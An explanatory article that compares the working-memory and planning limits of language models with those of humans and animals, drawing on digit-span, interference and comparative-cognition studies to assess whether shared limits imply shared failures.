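# Assessing artificial intelligence by analogy with human and animal intelligence

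## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Assessing artificial intelligence by analogy means giving an artificial system a task that psychologists devised for people or other animals, and drawing conclusions about the system from what the same result would mean in a living creature. Today the system is often a language model, a kind of neural network that learns to predict text and is used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Public discussion tends to start from successes, such as a model passing a bar exam, but a failure can also be a starting point.

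In one familiar memory test, a person listens to a string of digits and repeats it backwards. Adults typically manage about five digits this way, and about seven in the original order. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave a written version of the test to six language models from 2024. The models repeated 50 digits in the original order with almost no errors, but when they had to reverse 15, the best scored 83% and the worst scored zero. Reports conflict on whether newer models share this weakness. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that performance on the reversed task collapsed across 15 frontier models (the most capable of their time), whereas Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, found that GPT-5.4 and eight other models had perfect or near-perfect scores on the same kind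 of test. When a person and a model do both fail, what can we conclude about the model?

### Ability, process and intelligence

What is being compared depends on what one wants to know. One question is whether the system can do the task, and up to what level of difficulty. The level at which its performance breaks down is its *failure point*. Another question is whether its *process*, the steps by which it gets from input to answer, resembles the steps a person takes. A third is whether the system is intelligent.

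These questions can easily have different answers. A pocket calculator adds better than any person, by a different process, and few people would call it intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a similar case in biology. A bat's wing consists of extended digits and an insect's wing is an outgrowth of its exoskeleton, yet both produce lift. Someone who asked only whether each animal can fly would miss this difference. Researchers who study animal minds usually want to go further and, in the words of the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, "discover how they do what they do".

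Inferring intelligence from an ability requires care for a different reason. Psychologists can infer a good deal from a person's memory score because human abilities tend to be correlated. People with a larger working memory, for example, are also better on average at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. A machine's abilities need not be correlated in the same way. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that exceed human performance on advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. De Langis and colleagues found no human-like correlation between models' memory scores and their scores on tests of attentional control and flexible rule-switching. However, they tested only six models, which is very few for finding a correlation, and *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* does report one between reversed recall and two tests of abstract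 reasoning.

An analogy with people or animals can help with each of these questions in a different way. It supplies a test of ability, a hypothesis about process, and a standard for judging intelligence, though people can reasonably dispute whether a human standard is the right one. On process, *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026) compared findings from 363 articles and concluded that human and artificial cognition seem to work in comparable ways and share weaknesses such as biases and distorted memories. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recommend the methods of comparative cognition, the study of minds across species, to avoid both overstating and understating what AI systems can do.

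Whether a system is conscious is a further question. A person reversing a list of digits usually feels the effort, but the score records only the answer, so a machine with the same score may or may not feel anything. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) also treats consciousness separately from reasoning.

### Working memory and planning

*Working memory* is the ability to hold a small amount of information ready and use it during a task. To work out a 15% tip on a $48 bill, a diner might calculate 10% ($4.80), remember that figure while halving it ($2.40), and add the two to get $7.20. Remembering $4.80 and halving it are each easy, but doing both at once is harder. Psychologists therefore distinguish storing information from manipulating it. Repeating digits in their original order mainly requires storage, while reversing them also requires some manipulation.

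This distinction matters for machines because a written test largely removes the need for storage. A person hears each digit only once, whereas a language model normally has the whole list available as text while it answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) makes the same point about a different memory test, where giving a model the history of the task removes the need to hold information and leaves only the need to work with it. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, and for the same reason they decline to treat the models' digit scores as estimates of capacity. A person who could reread the list would do far better than five digits. Human and model scores may therefore measure different things even though the instructions match.

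*Planning* is choosing a sequence of actions by working out their consequences before acting. Someone with three errands may notice that the library closes at noon, the pharmacy opens at eleven and ice cream melts in a warm car, and so decide to go to the library first, then the pharmacy, then the supermarket. A commuter who takes the usual road to work isn't planning in this sense, but has to plan when a bridge on the route is closed.

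Planning quickly gets harder as the number of tasks grows. Three errands can be done in six possible orders, and six errands in 720. People restructure the problem and accept a solution that is good enough instead of comparing every order. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and Tremblay and colleagues connect it with the limited capacity of human thought. Planning also draws on working memory, because the planner has to keep one half-finished order in mind while trying out another.

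### How a language model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph of output takes many such rounds.

The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. During training, a program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token becomes a little more probable. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on human judgements of its replies, so that it follows instructions. A *reasoning model* has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps become part of the text, so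 the model can use them when predicting later tokens, much as a person uses notes on scrap paper. Being trained this way does not imply that a language model can only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does.

*Attention* is the operation by which the model weights earlier parts of its input when computing the next step. Inside the model each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which the model revises layer by layer. To revise the vector of token $i$, an attention operation computes a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point,

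$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ stands for information from token $j$ and the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. Millière and Buckner give the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". If "it" puts a large weight on "class", the model can treat the class, and not the student, as the thing that was easy. Many of these operations run side by side in each layer.

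Transformers, the type of network that most language models use, have a mechanism called attention, which can be confused with human attention. People have executive control, which lets them pick out what is relevant when several things compete for notice. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) point out in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that transformers contain no explicit implementation of it.

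The *context window* is the stretch of text that a model can take as input at one time. In some models it now holds millions of tokens, which gives them a better memory for wording than any human reader has. Oh and Linzen (2026) note that a model can accurately recall specific words from many pages earlier.

But a model may still use the contents of its context window badly. Since the attention weights add up to 1, more weight on one passage leaves less for the rest, and if many passages look alike, the model has to single out the right one. For example, a hospital record might list repeated blood pressure readings over 12 hours. A doctor might want the first reading or the latest, and both are in the text. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) uses this example to introduce tests of 39 models. As similar entries accumulated, accuracy on questions about the latest value fell from 94%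 to 3%. Accuracy on the earliest value held up much longer, but fell to 25% with the most entries. Psychologists call this *interference*, meaning that similar items disrupt the use of a remembered one.

Interference could also help explain the models' difficulty with reversing digits. There are only ten digits, so a list of 15 must contain repeats, and the right continuation after a 7 depends on which 7 the answer has reached. But the same is true of forward repetition, which the models do almost perfectly, so repeats alone cannot be the explanation. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* suggests that the interference may arise during the manipulation itself, in which case a system with perfect storage could still have a strict limit.

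### Competence and performance

*Competence* is what a system is able to do, and *performance* is what it does on a given occasion or test. A tired but fluent English speaker might say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table", probably because "cabinet" is closer to the verb than "keys" is. This lapse in performance leaves the speaker's competence intact, since the speaker still knows how English verbs agree with their subjects and would correct the sentence at once if asked about it an hour later.

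A system can also perform well without the competence that its score suggests. *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training photographs of malignant lesions. Millière and Buckner conclude that performance is "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning evidence that further findings can overturn.

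Under this distinction, a model's failure to reverse 15 digits has at least two possible explanations. The model may have no general procedure for reversing a list, or it may have one that something else interferes with, such as the wording of the instructions. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' failures on another memory task could reflect misunderstanding of the task rather than a lack of capacity. The question is easier to settle for people, because most can slowly reverse 50 digits with pencil and paper, which shows that their difficulty without them lies in memory. A language model in effect already has the digits written down, so it can't be helped in the same way, and its failure doesn't automatically point to memory.

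### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. Bennett (2024), in *The Evolution of Human Intelligence*, lists them as computation, algorithm and implementation. These are, respectively, the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure.

In the sum 36 + 59, the problem is to find the total, and any system that reliably returns 95 has solved it. The procedure can vary. One person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. Another rounds 59 up to 60, adds it to 36 to get 96, and subtracts 1. The physical realisation can also vary, because a brain or a computer chip can carry out either procedure.

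The correct answer, 95, doesn't show which procedure produced it, but a wrong answer may. Someone who adds columns and forgets to carry gets 85, while someone who rounds and forgets to take 1 away gets 96. A test that counts only failures would score these two people the same, but they differ in their *error pattern*, which is the set of items a system gets wrong and the wrong answers it gives. A few wrong answers are still weak evidence. A person who adds columns and takes 6 + 9 to be 16 also gets 96, so one would want to see many wrong answers before naming the procedure.

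Hou and colleagues found that people and language models share one pattern of errors on the 2-back task but differ in their overall error rates. In this task, letters appear one after another, and the participant indicates whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Some letters are lures, which match an earlier letter at the wrong distance. People and language models both accept lures as matches more often than other non-matching letters. But the models on average also accepted 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, while people accepted 7%. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared effect of the lures does not establish a shared process.

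In Marr's terms, the question of ability concerns the problem level and the question of process concerns the procedure level. Brains are made of neurons and computers of silicon, but this difference in physical realisation doesn't by itself settle whether their procedures differ. Intelligence has no level of its own in the scheme, and people disagree about whether it depends only on which problems a system can solve or also on how it solves them.

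The argument from shared limits is that artificial systems, like people and other animals, can keep only so much in mind and plan only so far ahead. They should therefore fail at the same points as people and animals do, and we can judge them by the standards we use for evolved minds. The main objection is that two systems can fail at the same point while working differently, just as two people can get 36 + 59 wrong using different methods. If so, we cannot infer the process from a shared failure point alone, and a standard that assumes the human process may not apply to the machine.

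## The argument from shared limits to shared failures

The argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. People and other animals have limited working memory, and so do artificial systems. (Empirical claim)
2. Both are also limited in how far ahead they can plan. (Empirical claim)
3. These limits determine where performance breaks down. (Empirical claim about causes)
4. So people, animals and machines should break down at the same points. (Inference from 1, 2 and 3)
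5. So the standards we use for evolved minds also apply to machines. (Inference from 4)

Psychologists can check the first two premises by setting harder and harder tasks until performance drops. The third is harder to check, because a person can also fail a memory test by mishearing a digit or losing interest. To show that memory is responsible, an experimenter has to change the load on memory and see whether the failure point moves, as it does when the person can take notes.

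Even if all three premises are true, step 4 doesn't follow. A five-litre bucket and a fifty-litre barrel both have a limited capacity, but they overflow at different points. The argument also needs the limits to be similar in size, and for reversing digits they aren't, since the best model that de Langis and colleagues tested did far better than adults typically do. A weaker version of step 4 is more plausible, namely that the same changes to a task, such as a longer list or more similar items, may make it harder for both people and machines, even if they fail at different points.

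Step 5 needs the further premise that we should judge systems alike if they fail alike. Experiments alone cannot establish this premise, because it depends on why we are judging the systems. A school that uses a memory test to select pupils wants something different from the score than a psychologist who uses it to study memory.

### Who argues this way

Tremblay and colleagues give the most extensive defence of the analogy, although they don't set it out in these steps. To show that human and artificial cognition are "very much alike", they compare the two on six functions, including memory, multitasking and reasoning. They point out that a neural network can lose its ability to recognise cats when it is trained on dogs, much as new learning in people makes older memories harder to retrieve. They also describe research in which language models made different financial forecasts depending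 on whether they were first given a high or a low number. People show the same bias, which psychologists call anchoring. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that such biases may come from the way learning systems are built as well as from biological limits.

But some of what they report counts against the argument. They write that AI systems handle parallel tasks without "the same resource bottlenecks" as people. Under a heavy load, people become slower and less accurate, while computers run short of memory or processing capacity. People also forget gradually, whereas early neural networks lost old abilities abruptly.

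The figure of 363 articles can also mislead, because it reflects how much literature the review covers, not how many experiments agree. Many of the articles concern only human cognition or only AI and don't compare people with machines, and the review doesn't combine their results statistically.

Tremblay and colleagues' position on standards partly supports step 5. They object that people demand more transparency from AI than from human decision-makers, who often can't explain their own choices. But they warn that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar understanding.

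In the 2026 essay *Human cognition has the same limitations we criticise in LLMs*, Rowe writes that cognitive overload in a complex discussion "maps precisely" to the limits of a context window. His claim is weaker than this wording suggests. He says he isn't claiming that brains literally work like language models. He wants to use the vocabulary of language models to describe human thinking, and the resemblance doesn't need a common cause for that purpose.

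In a 2026 article in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, Wang, Liu and Zou similarly compare human failures under overload with AI failures on tasks that exceed the context window. They propose that both kinds of system have a "bounded workspace" and use chunking, or treating several items as one unit. They regard metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, as distinguishing humans from AI.

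The context window is a poor match for working memory, though, because the most human-looking failures happen well inside it, when similar entries interfere with one another. Rowe also says that both people and models lose track of earlier content and favour what is recent, but in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* the models did better on the earliest value than on the latest. Chunking differs too. Rowe's expert pianist has learned to see a chord where a beginner sees separate notes, whereas developers normally fix a model's tokens before training begins.

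### Why limits might determine failures

Resource-rational analysis, which explains many human errors as the result of using scarce computation well, offers the best support for the third premise. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) notes that psychologists often find people irrational and error-prone, while computer scientists admire how many different problems people can solve. He traces both impressions to limited computation, which forces people to rely on shortcuts that lead to errors but has also made them very good at using the resources they have.

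In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, which is the average value $u(x)$ of the possible outcomes $x$, weighted by their probabilities. That theory ignores the effort of working out the probabilities. The resource-rational version asks which computation $c$ the agent should carry out, and the answer is the one that maximises

$$\max_a \; E_{p_c(x \mid a)}\big[u(x)\big] - \mathrm{cost}(c),$$

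where $p_c$ is the estimate of the probabilities that the computation produces. The first term is the expected value of the action that looks best after the computation, and the second is what the computation costs in time or effort.

Suppose a driver can compare routes before setting off. Checking one alternative saves six minutes of driving on average, a second saves three more, and each further check saves half as much as the one before. If a check takes a minute, she should stop after three, because a fourth would save only 45 seconds. She will sometimes miss the fastest route, but further checks would on average take more time than they saved. Her limit therefore explains both why she makes errors and when they begin, as the third premise requires.

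The same calculation counts against step 4. A navigation program that needs only six seconds per check should make six checks before it stops. The driver and the program follow the same rule but miss different routes because each check takes them a different amount of time. Resource-rational analysis also assumes that evolution, learning or design has tuned a system to use its computation well, and how far this holds for language models is an open question.

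The contravariance principle gives a different reason to expect likeness. Cao and Yamins proposed in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. A tree, an umbrella or a newspaper will keep off light rain, but buildings that survive a hurricane have a lot in common. If the principle holds for minds, it would explain *convergence*, in which unrelated systems independently reach similar solutions because they face similar problems.

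Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about neural networks. They measure how hard a task is for one layer of a network by a number $m(\varepsilon)$. This is the smallest number of units in that layer that a network of a given design must put to use if its error on the task is to be at most $\varepsilon$. Now take two networks that solve the task, and suppose that a linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other, both at this layer and at the next. If the layer has $d$ units in the first network, then at least a fraction

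$$\frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

of them have individual counterparts in the second. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task forces the network to use 80, at least 80 have a counterpart.

Another of their theorems removes part of the starting assumption. If minimal networks, which have no redundant units, are alike at the final layer, they are almost always alike at the earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi also cite supporting experiments, in which networks with different starting points came to work more alike when their tasks were harder, even though their individual connection strengths differed more. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether real brains and current AI systems are minimal.

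All of this concerns systems that succeed, whereas the argument from shared limits concerns systems that fail. A network that meets a strict standard of accuracy also meets any looser one, so allowing more error never increases $m(\varepsilon)$, the number of units a network needs. When $m(\varepsilon)$ falls, the guaranteed likeness falls with it. If a network can stay within the permitted error without using any of these units, $m(\varepsilon)$ is zero and the theorem guarantees no likeness. Two failing networks may still be alike, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Yamins and Nayebi themselves say the principle does not apply to networks with low performance.

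A task can also be hard for people without being hard in the sense of the principle. Hardly anyone can reverse 50 digits in their head, but a very short computer program can, and so can many other programs that work in different ways. Success at the task therefore tells us little about the process behind it. Yamins and Nayebi advise researchers against highly simplified tasks for this reason, and many classic memory tests are extremely simple.

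The principle could still be indirectly relevant to failure. If a person and a model solve moderately hard problems by the same process, a weakness in that process may show up in both on harder problems. But the failure point would also depend on the available resources, just as the same sorting program runs out of memory sooner on a phone than on a server.

### Limits that machines do not share

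Griffiths starts from the same connection between limits and behaviour and argues that human and machine intelligence should differ. He names three limits that shape human intelligence:

- **Time.** A person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which by Griffiths's estimate would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud.
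- **Computation.** A person has one brain with fixed processing power, while engineers can give a machine more computers.
- **Communication.** People can't copy the contents of their brains to one another, so they depend on language and teaching. Developers can copy what one machine has learned directly to another.

Griffiths adds that other animals share these limits. The limits are therefore a reason to expect people and animals to be alike, but not a reason to expect either to be like machines.

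His argument weakens the first premise but does not refute it. A machine's memory is finite, and models with very long context windows still confuse similar entries. But engineers can change the design or add hardware, so a machine's limit depends partly on its developers' budget. The failure point researchers measure in one model may not hold for its successor, whereas adults a decade from now will probably remember about as many digits as adults do today.

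Griffiths challenges the second premise more directly. He argues that people divide long problems into subgoals only because their computation is limited, and that a machine with enough computation could plan all the way to the end. His example is the Rubik's cube. Every scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their method, which uses memorised sequences and intermediate goals such as finishing one side, can be described in a short booklet.

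However, a lookup table for one puzzle is a special case. A reasoning model given an unfamiliar problem has to write out its steps, and every step takes time and electricity. Tremblay and colleagues note that processing time, energy costs and delay constrain AI systems in practice. Such systems' planning is therefore limited, but the limits vary with how much their operators are willing to spend.

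Griffiths accepts the third premise for people, since it is the claim of resource-rational analysis. But the premise counts against step 4, because if limits determine failures, systems with different limits should fail differently.

Some machines do face the human combination of limits. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has to act on its own, with little power and only a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth. He expects such a machine to have similar characteristics to people. The analogy may therefore suit an autonomous robot better than a language model in a data centre.

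On step 5, Griffiths thinks machines have a different kind of intelligence, shaped by different problems, rather than none. Machines' lack of a limit on communication also affects which standards make sense for them. When developers copy a model, they copy its errors too, and Tremblay and colleagues warn that one error may affect millions of decisions at once. A tired doctor makes mistakes with her own patients, and licensing exams for individual doctors were never meant to detect a mistake that every doctor in the country would make on the same day.

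### Four sources of a shared failure

Language models make some recognisably human errors, such as anchoring, which is puzzling if their limits differ so much from those of humans. There are at least four possible explanations for a shared failure, and each predicts something different.

*Common descent* means that two species inherited the failure from the same ancestor. If they did, close relatives should share the failure more often than distant ones, including details of it that serve no purpose. People and language models have no common ancestor, so descent can't explain their similarities. Something like descent may explain why models resemble each other, since many have similar designs and training data. Tremblay and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes as one another, while people's mistakes vary more. Ten models failing a test in a human-like way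 may therefore be much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

*A task that defeats any imperfect solver* can produce the same failure point in systems with nothing else in common. Suppose a puzzle takes $n$ steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and a solver gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then $p^n$. A solver that is right 99% of the time on each step has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step puzzle, and its chance drops below half at 69 steps. This calculation assumes no limit on memory or planning, so it also provides an alternative to the third premise. If this explanation is right, a person and a machine with the same error rate per step will fail at the same puzzle length, whatever process they use, and their mistakes will fall at random places, with no tendency towards the same wrong answers. Researchers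 can test for this by comparing both with a simple program that makes random slips.

The argument from shared limits requires a constraint common to both kinds of system. Interference is a good candidate. Any memory that finds an item by matching it to a cue will have trouble when many stored items match, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. If interference causes the shared failure, relaxing the constraint, for example by making the stored items easier to tell apart, should move the point at which both kinds of system fail. The failure should also appear in machines that have never learned from anything people produced.

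*Imitation* means that a model fails like a person because it learned from what people wrote. Barenholtz makes this case in *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not*, a response to a finding by Apple researchers that language models suddenly break down on puzzles above a certain complexity and produce less reasoning on harder ones. He argues that people rarely write out long, flawless chains of reasoning. They skip steps, simplify and stop early. He also says that connections in people's language weaken with distance because their memory of earlier words fades. A model that learns from this language picks up the same habits, even though its own record of the text doesn't fade. Better memory alone might not help such a model, because the limit lies in the training data.

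If models share human failures because they imitate human writing, they should fail like people where that writing reflects a human limit, and training them on other data should remove the failure. Barenholtz reports no experiment that tests this, and the existing evidence is mixed. Models can repeat far longer lists of digits than people can, but this is consistent with his account, because people who write down a long number usually have it in front of them and so their writing shows little trace of the limit. The models' better recall of the earliest value in a long record is harder to reconcile with his account, since a learned preference for nearby text should favour the latest value.

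Barenholtz also qualifies his argument in a postscript, granting that people solve such puzzles with visual imagination or pen and paper, not by language alone. In that case, the models may fail because the successful human process is largely missing from the text, not because the models have copied a human failure.

Human writing contains corrections as well as errors, which complicates the prediction further. In a well-known problem, people read a description of a woman called Linda and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tremblay and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 avoided the mistake, but did significantly worse when the researchers changed "Linda" to "Bob". The model may have learned the published answer to the Linda problem. Imitation can therefore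 make a model look less prone to human error than it is, at least on tests that psychologists have written about for decades.

To test whether imitation or a shared limit causes the failure, researchers could train the same kind of network on material that people didn't write, such as artificial sequences of symbols, and give it an equivalent memory task. If the failure remained, imitation of human text couldn't be the only cause.

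## How memory limits compare in people, animals and language models

The argument's first premise is that people, other animals and artificial systems all have limited working memory. The best-known estimate for people dates from 1956, when the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at seven items, plus or minus two. Seventy years later, Wang and colleagues showed 50 adults in the United States digits one at a time on a screen. The adults recalled an average of 6.88 digits.

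People can group several items into one chunk in memory. Someone who sees 1 9 6 9 2 0 0 1, for example, may store two years instead of eight digits. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that people can hold only about four chunks when they can't group the items further or repeat them silently.

In a 1980 experiment, a student known as S.F. practised recalling digits for about 230 hours and raised his span from seven to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to store groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, his span dropped back to about six. Practice had greatly increased his span for digits, apparently without enlarging his memory.

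### Monkeys, crows and a chimpanzee

Animals can't recite digits, so researchers usually test them with pictures. In a typical experiment a few coloured squares appear, the screen goes blank, and the squares return with one colour changed. The animal earns a reward for picking the changed square. Suppose it has stored $K$ of the $N$ colours. If one of those changed, it knows the answer, and otherwise it guesses among the squares it didn't store. It will then be right with probability

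$$\frac{K}{N} + \frac{N-K}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N-K} = \frac{K+1}{N}.$$

An animal that can store four colours should be right on half the trials with ten squares, and researchers can use its score to calculate $K$, the number of colours it can store.

Timothy Buschman, Earl Miller and colleagues reported in 2011 that monkeys can remember about four items on a task of this kind, roughly as many as people can. Each half of the visual field had its own limit, so an extra square on the left impaired memory for the others on the left but not for those on the right. In 2017 Dmitry Balakhonov and Jonas Rose found that carrion crows did about as well as monkeys, and that the two halves of their visual field were also largely independent. The last common ancestor of crows and monkeys lived more than 300 million years ago, and a crow's brain has no layered cortex like a monkey's. Very different brains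 may therefore arrive at a similar capacity of a few items, although each experiment used only a handful of animals, which had trained for a long time.

A young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to do better than people on a memory test that the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described in 2007. Numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, hardly long enough for a single eye movement, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that young chimpanzees might have something like a photographic memory.

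The case that chimpanzee memory exceeds human memory rested on comparing Ayumu with students who had practised far less with numerals. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that two people who practised the task became as accurate as Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result the next year. Practice doesn't explain everything, because Ayumu's mother, Ai, had worked with numerals for much longer than he had and did worse, so age may matter among chimpanzees.

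Tests of language models raise the same difficulty, and it is harder to correct because the test may have been in the model's training text, as the Linda problem may have been in GPT-4's. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their 13 tasks but did not check.

### Storing a list and reversing it

Language models show nothing like a limit of four or seven items when they only have to repeat text. All nine models that Wang and colleagues tested recalled lists of up to 20 digits perfectly. De Langis and colleagues tested lists of up to 50 digits and found no upper limit. They used six open models from 2024, a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. Because a model's score can depend on the wording of a prompt, they gave each task in 30 versions with different phrasing and layout.

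Reversing 15 digits was much harder. Llama 3.1 70B did best and Qwen2-7B worst, and the other four models scored between 18% and 59%. People would do worse still, since de Langis and colleagues estimate from published norms that only about 14% of people can reverse even seven digits.

They also used two tests that combine remembering with another task. In the operation span, the participant checks whether a sum such as (5 × 2) + 1 = 8 is correct, receives a digit to remember, and repeats this until asked to recall the digits. The reading span replaces the sums with sentences, which the participant judges as sensible or not.

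| Test | Six language models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 digits in original order | 99–100% | 0% |
| 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |

De Langis and colleagues found that the models' lead over people was smaller on the operation and reading spans than on plain repetition, and concluded that extra processing disrupts recall in models much as it does in people. The reversal scores support this conclusion better than the span scores. Every model scored above 90% on the operation span, so any disruption there was slight. The human figures also come from other published studies, in which people did not take the same written tests.

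Hou and colleagues tested 54 open models, some of them very small, and found that they were better than people at recalling long lists of digits but worse at reversing short ones. With nine digits in the original order, the models on average got 75% of lists right, compared with 33% for people. With only three digits in reverse order, the models got 61% right and people 96%. On the operation span task, the models recalled 58% of letters and people 76%, but the 33 models that could manage the shortest lists did about as well as people.

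Model size accounts for part of this weakness. Reversal lowered the average model's score by 37 percentage points more than it lowered people's, but for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters the difference was 15 points. Newer models may no longer have the weakness, since Wang and colleagues report scores near the maximum for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026. However, they also report near-maximum scores for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, whereas de Langis and colleagues measured 18% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Differences between the two teams' procedures must therefore explain some of the disagreement, and nobody yet knows how much of the apparent progress is real.

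Writing out intermediate steps did not reliably help. De Langis and colleagues compared versions of several models with and without this reasoning. It improved some weak models on reversed digits, but none became perfect, and it did not improve scores on the reading span. Most errors came from reasoning that repeated itself or introduced things that were not in the task.

### Giving a model a small memory

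Wang and colleagues wanted to know what it takes to make a model's memory as bad as a person's when it is far better by default. They asked because developers use language models to stand in for students or customers, and a simulated student who never forgets is a poor guide to what real students will remember.

They gave people and models ten memory tasks, which included digit lists, a story to retell and a map to memorise. People saw the material for a limited time and then lost access to it. To compare the results, Wang and colleagues looked at the whole spread of scores and not only the averages. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their measure of human likeness is

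$$1 - \int \big|F_{\text{people}}(t) - F_{\text{model}}(t)\big|\,dt ,$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of participants, or of the model's attempts, that score $t$ or less. If every person recalled 7 digits out of a possible 20 and a model always recalled 20, the likeness would be 0.35. If both always recalled 7, it would be 1.

Asking the models to behave like participants in a psychology experiment made no difference to their digit scores. Reminding them that people forget things helped a few models. A stronger intervention made the model read the material, write at most four labelled notes, and answer from the notes alone. The limit of four comes from Cowan's estimate of human working memory capacity. This restriction raised likeness to people on the digit task by as much as 0.61, for the small model Qwen3-8B. On questions about a factual passage, it raised likeness by 0.29 for Llama 3 8B and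 had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Because the notes are free text, one note can hold much more than one human chunk, so the four-note limit does not exactly match human memory capacity.

Even when the models scored the same as people, they made different kinds of errors. Models that had been reminded of human forgetfulness tended to return a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Of their wrong answers, 87% had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. Models with four notes tended to cut the list short. After one wrong digit, the chance that the next was also wrong was 71% for people, 56% for the reminded models and 94% for the models with notes.

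Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the full records of five human participants. Records from the digit task made it more human-like on that task but not on a word-recognition task, and records from the word-recognition task likewise helped only on their own task. A person with poor working memory would tend to do badly at both. GPT-5.4 seems to have copied the level of performance in the records without taking on a general memory limit that would produce it.

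These experiments show that restricting a model's storage is enough to move its failure point towards the human one. They also show that the restriction has to be imposed from outside the model, which is evidence against the first premise as it applies to storage.

### Old values and new ones

Interference gives the premise better support. *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) describes in detail the tests of 39 models introduced earlier with the example of blood pressure readings. (Another version of the paper has a slightly different title and percentages.) A model first reads one value for each of 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism". It then reads updates in mixed order, such as "visual art: baroque", until each category has had between 3 and 300 updates. Finally, it has to give either the first value or the latest one. The text is the same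 in both cases, so the difficulty of finding something in a long document can't explain a difference between them.

Psychologists distinguish *retroactive* interference, in which new material disrupts memory for old, from *proactive* interference, in which old material disrupts memory for new. Questions about the first value measure retroactive interference, and questions about the latest value measure proactive interference. Accuracy on the first value was 96% with 50 updates per category, but it fell to 75% with 100 and 44% with 200. Accuracy on the latest value had fallen to 85% with only three updates. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, telling models to ignore the old values helped only a little.

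To get one number for each model and each kind of question, Chattaraj and Raj compute

$$\int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\, d\log_{10}(N+1),$$

where $A(N)$ is the percentage correct after $N$ updates per category. The logarithm stops the longest lists from dominating the result. A model that never made a mistake would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, by 69.5 points on average.

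The models differed widely, though. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had the best score on first values, 186.4, but scored only 21.9 on latest values. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values. The latter score corresponds to an average accuracy of about 91%, so severe interference from old values is not inherent to language models. The length of a model's context window had no detectable relation to how well it remembered first values, further evidence that the window is a poor counterpart to working memory. Larger models did better on first values but not reliably on latest ones.

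Models hardly ever invented a value. When they failed to give the latest value, 56% of their errors were older values from the same category. People make a similar mistake when they type an old password. In most of the other errors, the model gave no value at all, and some of these failures may come from trouble following the task's format rather than from memory.

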